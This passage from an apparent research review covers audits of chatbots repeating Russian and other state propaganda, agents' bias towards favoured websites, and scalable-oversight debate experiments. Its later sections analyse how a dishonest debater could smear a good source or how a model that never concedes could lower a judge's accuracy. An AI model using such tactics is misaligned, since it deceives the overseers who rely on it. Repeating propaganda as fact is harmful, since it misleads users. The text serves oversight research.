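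Assistants cited other Russian sources much more often. About 18% of the responses cited state media or sites tied to Russian intelligence or influence campaigns, rising from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for malicious ones, which demanded examples or sources for a pro-Russian view. These figures count all citations, and an answer may cite state media to contradict it. In a more telling case, ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani website's repost of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. It did so in three languages, alongside verified sources, so a reader who knew to distrust RT would have had no warning that the article came from there.

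Data voids do not rule out deliberate manipulation. An invented event starts in a void, because reputable outlets have no reason to report on something that did not happen. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, gives the example of a Danish F-16 pilot who never existed. Riddle, a site about Russian politics, likewise argues that the academic findings are compatible with NewsGuard's. Millions of articles a year will fill many gaps, whether or not the network aims at particular ones.

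An assistant can face a void where a human reader does not, because it may be unable to read a reliable report that has been published. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, notes that most major news organisations block AI companies' crawlers and charge readers for access, while state media are free and open (FDD, 2026).

The audits provide less evidence about the other route, through training data. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The study found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. This suggests that controlling most of the text in a language can shape a model, though the Pravda network has far less control over text in English.

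### The audits of 2026

NewsGuard also regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news, whatever their origin. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to developers letting chatbots answer more questions they would once have declined and giving them access to the web. In January 2026 the rate was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That test used ten claims, so replacing one that every chatbot repeats with one that none repeats would lower the rate by ten points. The fall from 35% may therefore reflect the choice of claims.

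In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR compared them with ordinary search engines, which it marked as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

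Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian influence operation. Miller's *AI Manipulation* gives a figure of 16.6% across 3,000 responses, which flyingpenguin, criticizing the study in *Haversack of RAG*, describes as chatbots playing along with made-up stories about one time in six. flyingpenguin accepts that result but thinks it falls well short of proving that Russia built the sites to influence AI.

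The highest rate comes from questions designed to land in data voids. For GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), published in October by the Global Disinformation Index, researchers found claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media barely covered, then asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them. Each model gave 128 answers on false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% and Mistral in 71%, but they handled it very differently. These are approximate shares of all 128 answers, worked out from GDI's percentages:

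| What the answer did | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it and flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without judgment | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

Claude's failure rate on the same answers is 20%, 28% or 70%, depending on whether an auditor counts only endorsements, adds neutral repetition, or counts every mention. Differences of this kind run through all the audits:

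| Audit | Questions | Responses | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, Pravda claims | 15 claims, three wordings | 450 | Repeated the claim, even with a caveat | 34% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 prompts | 416 | Confirmed the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions, five languages | 300 | Cited a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| NPR | 15 claims, two wordings | 180 | Did not fully debunk the claim | About 25% |
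| GDI | Claims from data voids | 256 | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70–71% |

GDI also tried blocking known bad sites. With a list of 191 sites blocked, only one of Claude's 34 answers had such a site in its search results, down from 30. Claude agreed with the claim about as often in both conditions (10 and 13 of 34 answers), though the sample is too small to show that blocking has no effect. NewsGuard had predicted problems with blocking because the Pravda network keeps adding domains and its claims originate elsewhere. A list of domains also misses reposts like the Azerbaijani one.

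Audits that count only links may miss some of the influence they are meant to detect. Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so GDI had to read the text of the answers to see which sources the model had used.

### From chosen questions to ordinary use

These audits show that widely used assistants sometimes repeat propaganda as fact, including in answers to neutral questions. They don't measure how often users receive such answers, because that also depends on how often users ask about planted stories. If one question in 10,000 concerned a planted story and an assistant endorsed the story 20% of the time, one answer in 50,000 would endorse a planted story. Nobody outside the companies knows how common such questions are. Google told NPR that the test queries were rare and unrepresentative, and the academic researchers ask AI companies to publish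 aggregated data on how people use their products.

Espreso Global, a Ukrainian news site, reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025. It says these visits were a small share of the larger outlets' traffic. The figure leaves out everyone who read an answer without clicking, and it includes people who clicked a link the assistant had warned them about.

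Even if disputes rarely depend on a single source, an overseer should not be very reassured, because a hostile source can steer a dispute towards a detail that only its own documents cover.

Audits also become less useful once companies have seen the questions. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. A company that fixes its answers to the published questions will pass the same test next time, even if the underlying weakness remains. Auditors therefore need new claims for each round, which makes the rounds hard to compare.

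The causes of a failure are even harder to determine from outside. An assistant may have found no reliable page, found one and ignored it, or answered from its training. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher on digital persuasion, in which AI tools were wrong more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. That fits the data-void explanation, but separating the causes properly would require changing the sources while keeping the question the same.

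### Sources that agents favour

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, come closer to doing this, in a setting with commercial stakes. They gave 12 models, most of them small or fast versions, 4,822 requests to find products, hotels or academic papers through live web search. A second model, which could not see where an item came from, judged which of the user's requirements the item met. The researchers then compared items from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated the results so each appeared in every position.

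Every model favoured some sites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. Ten of the 12 favoured Booking.com, for example, while half avoided Expedia. The preference often outweighed the item's merits. Song and colleagues looked at pairs where the agent chose only one item and one of the two met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, agents typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. That fell to 19% when both sites were neutral, and to 2% when the better item came from the favoured site and the worse one from the disfavoured site.

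Changing only the source label changed what the models chose. In shopping, they were 19 to 65 percentage points more likely, depending on the model, to select a product under a favoured site's name than under a disfavoured one's. A shopper might prefer a site for good reasons that the judged requirements leave out, such as delivery or returns. Even so, an agent that passes over the product that better matches the user's request is giving the source more weight than the evidence it was shown.

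Training can create this habit even from accurate information about a source. The researchers trained three small models to choose the better of two products, and in one version an invented shop supplied the better product 80% of the time. The models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. They had correctly learned that the shop's products were usually better, as an overseer should learn about a source, but they kept relying on this when it no longer helped them choose.

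The preference was stronger when information was missing. When a listing gave no price, agents sometimes reasoned that a favoured shop usually had low prices. Adding the same price to both listings reduced the preference by 3 to 28 points in the five models tested. Telling the models that the web address had no bearing on price barely changed the preference, while telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap reduced it by 7 to 23 points. The second instruction works by adding an opposing bias, so its writer must already know which site the model disfavours.

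### Whether users check

If an assistant misjudges a source, the user may still catch the mistake. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines 489,283 exchanges from two collections, one of chats that people had posted publicly and one of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. In about 369,000 of these exchanges, the user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation.

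The assistants appealed to research, experts, reports or another outside authority in 31.9% of those answers, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. A small manual check suggested that about a third of the detected appeals were false matches. Correcting for this still leaves about 16 appeals for every link. The saved records may omit some links that users saw, so the true gap could be smaller.

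Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges. This figure overstates how often they scrutinise sources, because it counts any proposed correction as a dispute, such as pointing out a fault in some code. But it leaves out people who opened a link or searched elsewhere without saying so. Rates varied between conversations, and were above 70% in the top tenth of those with at least five such exchanges.

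Asking an assistant whether it is sure means relying on it to check its own claim, but this can still help if it goes back to the evidence. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually produces a better answer. Opening the cited page is a stronger check, and is sometimes necessary. In research described by NPR, about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the sources cited.

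### What developers say their assistants should do

In response to the NPR audit, OpenAI pointed to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under the spec, the assistant should "focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company designed Claude to give accurate and reliable information, and "to note when claims are disputed" or when sources conflict or have a particular viewpoint.

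The OpenAI passage gives clear guidance when both good and bad sources are available. In a data void there may be no reliable source to focus on, so Anthropic's aim of saying who made the claim is more useful. Claude did this when GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It reported that every account it could find came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry, and that it had found no independent confirmation, in effect counting the reports as one source. When NPR asked about a supposed petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT similarly traced the reported signature numbers to Chinese state media.

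The assistants do not do this consistently. About a fifth of Claude's answers in GDI's test presented the false or contested claim as true, contrary to Anthropic's stated aim. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers to the Volnoye question ranged from finding no evidence of a Russian takeover to stating it as fact. Assistants can also give a warning too late to help. Meta AI told NPR's testers that a false story about Ukrainian soldiers came from the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published the story, which came from a video impersonating it, so the attribution gave a forgery the magazine's credibility. Meta AI mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph.

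## Debate experiments in which the evidence is disputed

When an AI assistant relies on a bad source, nobody in the conversation has a reason to point it out. In a debate, the opponent does, because each debater wants the judge to distrust the other's evidence. But the best-known debate experiments can't show whether this helps a judge who doesn't know which sources to trust, because all their evidence came from a single text that everyone accepted as true.

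### Debates over a hidden text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. The debaters could reveal short passages, which the software highlighted as verbatim quotes. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert defended an answer that had an even chance of being wrong. With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy.

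In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stories from the same collection and had better results with AI debaters. A program compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if it matched exactly. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. For language-model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

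Much of the judges' accuracy depended on the checked quotations. Language-model judges became less accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote. They were most accurate when the debaters could only quote, because free argument helped the side defending the wrong answer. The judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, although they were told not to.

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This is encouraging for training models to win debates, but the researchers limit their conclusion to debates with verified evidence. Without such evidence, a debater could invent a story that made the wrong answer seem right, and the judge could not detect it. The researchers expect useful debates to rest on evidence such as quotations from "trusted sources or data",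 which assumes that the overseer already knows which sources to trust.

Debate also helped less when there was no hidden text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge was weaker than the debaters and had the same information, it did little or no better with a debate than when answering alone.

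Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so they also let the AI choose which answer to defend. A judge who heard only a consultant was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer. A judge who heard a debate accepted right choices slightly less often than with a consultant, and wrong choices much less often.

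### COVID-19 claims and biased judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) came closer to an overseer's real position by using real-world claims, conflicting sources and judges who already had opinions. It used 121 claims about COVID-19 from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. The researchers chose 68 judges from 650 survey respondents. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

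GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. The researchers took short results from Google searches, had GPT-4o expand them into longer passages, and gave it these as sources. Accurate sources supported the true version of each claim, and misinformation supported the false version. Judges recorded a first opinion, followed three rounds of argument in which they could ask questions, and then gave a verdict. They could not consult the sources.

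| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points each. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics, though the smaller advantage could be due to chance. Mainstream judges did badly in consultancy largely because they were talked out of correct answers, which happened in 22.9% of their consultancies and 8.6% of their debates.

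The published counts also show that the judges often followed the consultant. They ended with the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant defended it, but in only 37% when the consultant defended the wrong one. Their confidence after consultancy was also misleading, with an average Brier score of 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. After debate, the average was 0.231.

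Some of debate's advantage may have come from the judges. All 68 did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Judges were about as accurate before the debate sessions as before the consultancy sessions, so the chosen group probably did not know much more about COVID-19. But they had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments.

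#### AI judges

AI models also judged the claims. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B were right after 69.8% and 70.7% of debates, about as often as the human judges. When GPT-4o received a persona based on one of the human judges, including that person's politics and beliefs about COVID-19, it was right 77.3% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and could adapt their arguments to it.

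It would be surprising if pretending to be a person with strong opinions made a model a better judge. Some of the gain may come from the fact that judges with personas were also told to count evidence as verified only if it came with a web address, and to compare the credibility of the two sides' evidence. Requiring a web address is a much weaker test than matching a quotation against a story, because a false statement with a web address would pass.

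#### What the debaters did with their sources

In some of the published transcripts, the debater defending the false answer cited respectable sources. One debate was about the claim that most people who recover from COVID-19 make antibodies, which is true. The debater arguing against it cited the World Health Organization and university research, but mostly on how long antibodies last and whether they prevent reinfection. The debater defending the claim pointed out that 94% of recovered patients in one of these studies had raised antibody levels. The human judge, who initially thought the claim was false, accepted it.

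An AI judge did worse on the claim that the virus is genetically dissimilar to coronaviruses found in pangolins, which is false according to the answer key. The debaters cited close figures for the genetic similarity, 90.32% and 91%. The debater defending the claim then said, without citing a source, that virologists require more than 95% similarity to call two viruses closely related. The judge asked for more information about this threshold but eventually chose that debater's answer. Knowing which journals to trust would not have helped, because the sources agreed and the dispute was about what "dissimilar" meant.

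The study classified the debaters' tactics but did not count attacks on sources separately. Debaters presented evidence that contradicted the other side in 67% of cases, and encouraged the judge to question the logic, evidence or sources behind a belief in 25% to 28%. Consultants who defended the wrong answer used the second tactic in 20% to 23% of cases, compared with 15% for those who defended the right one. The category is too broad for a firm conclusion, but the difference suggests that casting doubt on evidence is not a reliable sign of honesty.

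### A debater for every document

In retrieval-augmented generation, a debate can have one participant for each document. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built a system of this kind called MADAM-RAG:

1. Each copy of a language model reads one document and answers the question from it.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, summarises the answers and explains which ones seem right.
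3. The first group reads this summary, and each member defends or revises its answer.
4. The process repeats until a limit, or until it can stop early, and the aggregator writes the final answer.

Suppose a system is asked when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third gives 1998, which is made up. The system should report the first two dates and leave out the third.

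On FaithEval, which tests whether models can resist false documents, MADAM-RAG was up to 15.8 points more accurate than the earlier methods. With Llama 3.3 70B, the aggregator added 19 points and the repeated rounds of debate added 5.3, so combining the separate readings mattered more than letting the participants argue.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a harder test of 500 questions. Each question came with an average of 3.8 documents supporting a valid answer and 1.7 that were false or irrelevant. The best existing method answered only 32.6% of the questions exactly right. MADAM-RAG did better, but it still had a lot of trouble when there were more false documents or when some valid answers had much less support than others.

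Each false document was a real one with the right answer replaced by a plausible wrong one. The rest of the text stayed the same, so a false document looked as trustworthy as a true one. Nobody in the discussion knew anything about who had written the documents or how accurate those writers had been before. The aggregator could only count the documents on each side, look for inconsistencies, or rely on the model's prior knowledge.

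### Conflicts in which neither source is wrong

Standard debate presents two opposing answers and asks which is right. This format suits some disagreements between sources much better than others. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, collected 458 questions with Google search results and had trained annotators decide how the results for each question were related. They also defined how a model should respond to each type:

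| Relation between the sources | Questions | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the compatible answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the latest information |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the inaccurate source |

The annotators identified differences between the sources in 297 cases. In 230 of these (77%), the sources complemented each other or disagreed about something unsettled, so a judge who had to declare one side right would often give a misleading answer. For example, whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city.

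Misinformation was rare partly because search engines try to keep it out of the top results. The questions came from existing test collections, so these proportions do not show how often each type of conflict occurs on the web. An adversary who targets an overseer's questions would make misinformation more common.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model tested, correctly identified the type of conflict 65.3% of the time. Without advice about types, models gave the right kind of response to 59% to 68% of the questions. Telling them the true type raised that share by 24 points on average, and having them predict the type first raised it by 9. For conflicting opinions, one version of Gemini improved from 36.2% to 73.3% when it predicted the type first.

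These distinctions also affect how an overseer should update a source's record. If a webpage from 2022 says that 32 countries recognise same-sex marriage and a newer one says 38, the older page may have been accurate when it appeared. Counting the difference as an error would penalise the source only because its page is old. A debater could exploit this by presenting an out-of-date figure as proof that the source publishes falsehoods. Showing the date of each document would let the judge reject that accusation without knowing anything else about the source.

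### Testimony and checking

A judge can use an opponent's criticism as a guide to what to check, or accept it because the critic seems knowledgeable. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that which of these the judge does may determine whether debate helps.

In this version, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic chooses whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right, and its verdict could serve as the reward in training. In the comparison condition, the same model defends its solution without a critic. The judge is scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

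| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. For example, a critic might supply an input that makes a program fail, and the judge could work through it. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the work far less often once a critic was present and treated the critic's view as testimony.

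The gains came mainly from rejecting wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting noticeably more correct ones. Rounds of argument after the critic's first statement added no measurable improvement. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models, so general ability could explain some of the pattern.

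If the rule holds, debate is less likely to work when the dispute is about sources. A judge can trace a failing program on paper, but cannot work out by reasoning alone whether a laboratory hid its funding. Unless the judge can look this up, they can only treat the accusation as testimony.

People with access to outside information do not always use it well, so a search engine cannot be treated as a trusted check. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied judges who knew that an AI system was right most of the time. In one of its two studies, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online, some with research advice from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. Some people may have looked mainly for supporting evidence, or found sources that repeated the same mistake.

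In the other study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which answered 75% correctly. Half of the participants first read arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. Because GPT-4 was right on three quarters of the questions, a 4-point drop in participants' accuracy on those would, for example, cancel a 12-point gain on the rest.

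Recchia and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare oversight methods with simply accepting the AI's answer. In the usual consultancy experiments, the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so accepting its answer is no better than a coin toss. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe debate's advantage over consultancy as a finding about such consultants. A deployed assistant may be right much more often, so debate would have to be more accurate to be worthwhile.

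### Cooperation instead of contest

Debaters who are trying to win have no reason to admit that their source is bad. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed that obstacle by asking two models to settle their disagreement together. The models start with different answers. In each round they identify the crux, the premise or step on which they differ, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. If they still disagree at the end, a judge decides.

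On three collections of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The researchers explain the gain by dividing the outcomes into agreement on the right answer, agreement on the wrong one, and continued disagreement. If the judge nearly always accepts an agreed answer, and picks the right side of a continuing disagreement with probability *q*, then

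$$\text{accuracy}\approx P(\text{agree on the right answer})+q\,P(\text{still disagree})$$

Suppose *q* is 0.55, and the models agree on the right answer 50% of the time, agree on the wrong one 20% of the time, and remain divided the other 30%. The judge is then right 66.5% of the time (0.5 + 0.55 × 0.3). In a standard debate the models never change sides, so the judge's accuracy is *q*, or 55%.

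The method assumes that both models are generally honest. The researchers say that a dishonest model would make debate and collaboration similarly vulnerable, but the formula suggests that collaboration can be more vulnerable. Suppose one model never gives up a false answer, while the honest model gives in 20% of the time. The two can then never agree on the right answer, so accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%. Accuracy in a standard debate would still be 55%, because the honest model would keep arguing.

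Looking for the crux of a disagreement could be very useful when honest models have read different documents. They might discover that they disagree only because one document is out of date, or because both documents rely on the same laboratory. An overseer who suspects that one of the models is hostile could still ask them to identify the crux, but should not treat their agreement as proof.

### Exposing a bad source and smearing a good one

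Suppose two debaters argue about whether more water is leaking through a dam than last year. The first says yes and cites a report by an engineering firm. The second says no, cites the dam operator's monthly bulletin, and accuses the firm of taking money from a group that is suing the operator. The first debater replies that the firm is independent and that the accusation is a smear.

If the firm took the money, the second debater has exposed a bad source and the first is covering for it. If it did not, the second debater has smeared a good source and the first is telling the truth. Both debaters want to win, so they have reason to say the same things in either case, and the judge cannot tell from the transcript which has happened.

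In a numerical example, the judge considers yes and no equally likely before reading anything. The bulletin is right 75% of the time. There is an 80% chance that the firm is independent, in which case it is right 90% of the time, and a 20% chance that it was paid to say yes whatever the facts.

With an independent firm, its report multiplies the odds of yes by 9 and the bulletin divides them by 3, so yes has a probability of 75%. With a paid firm, the report is worthless and yes has a probability of only 25%. A judge who can't tell which kind of firm it is should put yes at about 52%. Over many debates like this one, the judge would do as follows:

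| How the judge treats the accusation | Right verdicts |
|---|---|
| Always believes it | 48% |
| Always dismisses it | 52% |
| Checks it, for example in court records of who paid the firm | 75% |

The judge learns nothing from the accusation itself, because the second debater would make it against any firm. A recommendation from the analyst who recommends every stock is uninformative for the same reason. Further rounds would help only if they produced something the judge could check.

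An accusation becomes informative if debaters make it less often when it is false. Suppose occasional trusted checks enforce a penalty for false accusations, and the second debater therefore accuses every paid firm but only a quarter of the independent ones. The judge should then say no after an accusation and yes without one, and would be right 68% of the time without checking the particular case. Letting the critic agree, as Elasky and colleagues do, could also help, because an objection is more informative when the critic doesn't always object.

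Judges can settle some accusations within the debate. If a debater has quoted half a sentence, the opponent can quote the other half. If a report contradicts itself or its totals do not add up, the opponent can show where. If two articles share an unusual mistake, the opponent can put them side by side as evidence of copying. An opponent may be much better than the judge at finding such flaws, and the judge then only has to confirm them.

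Accusations of bias, secret payments or past dishonesty usually concern facts outside the debate. A debater can also make one in a single sentence, while a proper defence may take several. The debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment had at most 150 words a round, so defending a source would leave fewer for the question itself.

If the overseer had compiled a source's track record before the debate, neither debater could change it, so it would help against vague smears. It would not show whether the source had a special reason to lie this time. The judge would also have to use the record, and many models that can identify the source with the better record ignore that information when they answer.

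### An experiment with sources of known reliability

None of these experiments varied the reliability of the sources while keeping the rest of the debate the same. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues used one trusted text. Rahman and colleagues used sources of different quality, but the accurate ones always supported the true answer. A judge could therefore do well by choosing the side with the better sources or by following the better argument, and the results do not show which method judges used. Wang and colleagues changed the number of false documents but gave the models no information about the documents' sources.

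An experiment that did vary reliability could work as follows:

1. Invent a town and a set of yes-or-no questions about it, so that no judge can answer from memory.
2. Create two sources, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and generate their claims at random at those rates. Use the questions on which they disagree.
3. In a fifth of the debates, let someone bribe the better source to give a fixed answer. Tell both debaters whether this has happened.
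4. Have one debater defend each answer, and let both say anything they like about the sources, including false accusations of bribery.
5. Show some judges each source's past record and withhold it from others.

The experiment would randomly assign each judge to one of four conditions: the two claims without a debate, a debate in which discussing the sources is forbidden, a debate in which it is allowed, and that same debate with one trusted check of an accusation. Random assignment would avoid the problem with practised and specially chosen judges in the COVID-19 study.

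When there is no bribe, the better source is right on 86% of the questions where the two disagree. A judge who sees the records can match that accuracy by always following the better source. If accuracy fell below this level when debaters could discuss the sources, smears would be a likely cause. When there is a bribe, the record is misleading, and an increase in accuracy would show that opponents can expose a bad source. Averaging the two cases could hide both effects, so the researchers would need to report each case separately.

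Each condition would need about 250 debates to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 85%. Sessions in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes, so judging four conditions would take people around 180 hours. Comparing bribed and honest sources, or judges with and without the records, would take longer. AI judges could run many more debates, but people would still have to judge some of them to show whether the results apply to human overseers.

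A harder version would replace the bribe with a source that builds up a good record and then lies about the question under debate. Only the opposing debater would warn the judge, and that debater might make the same accusation against an honest source.
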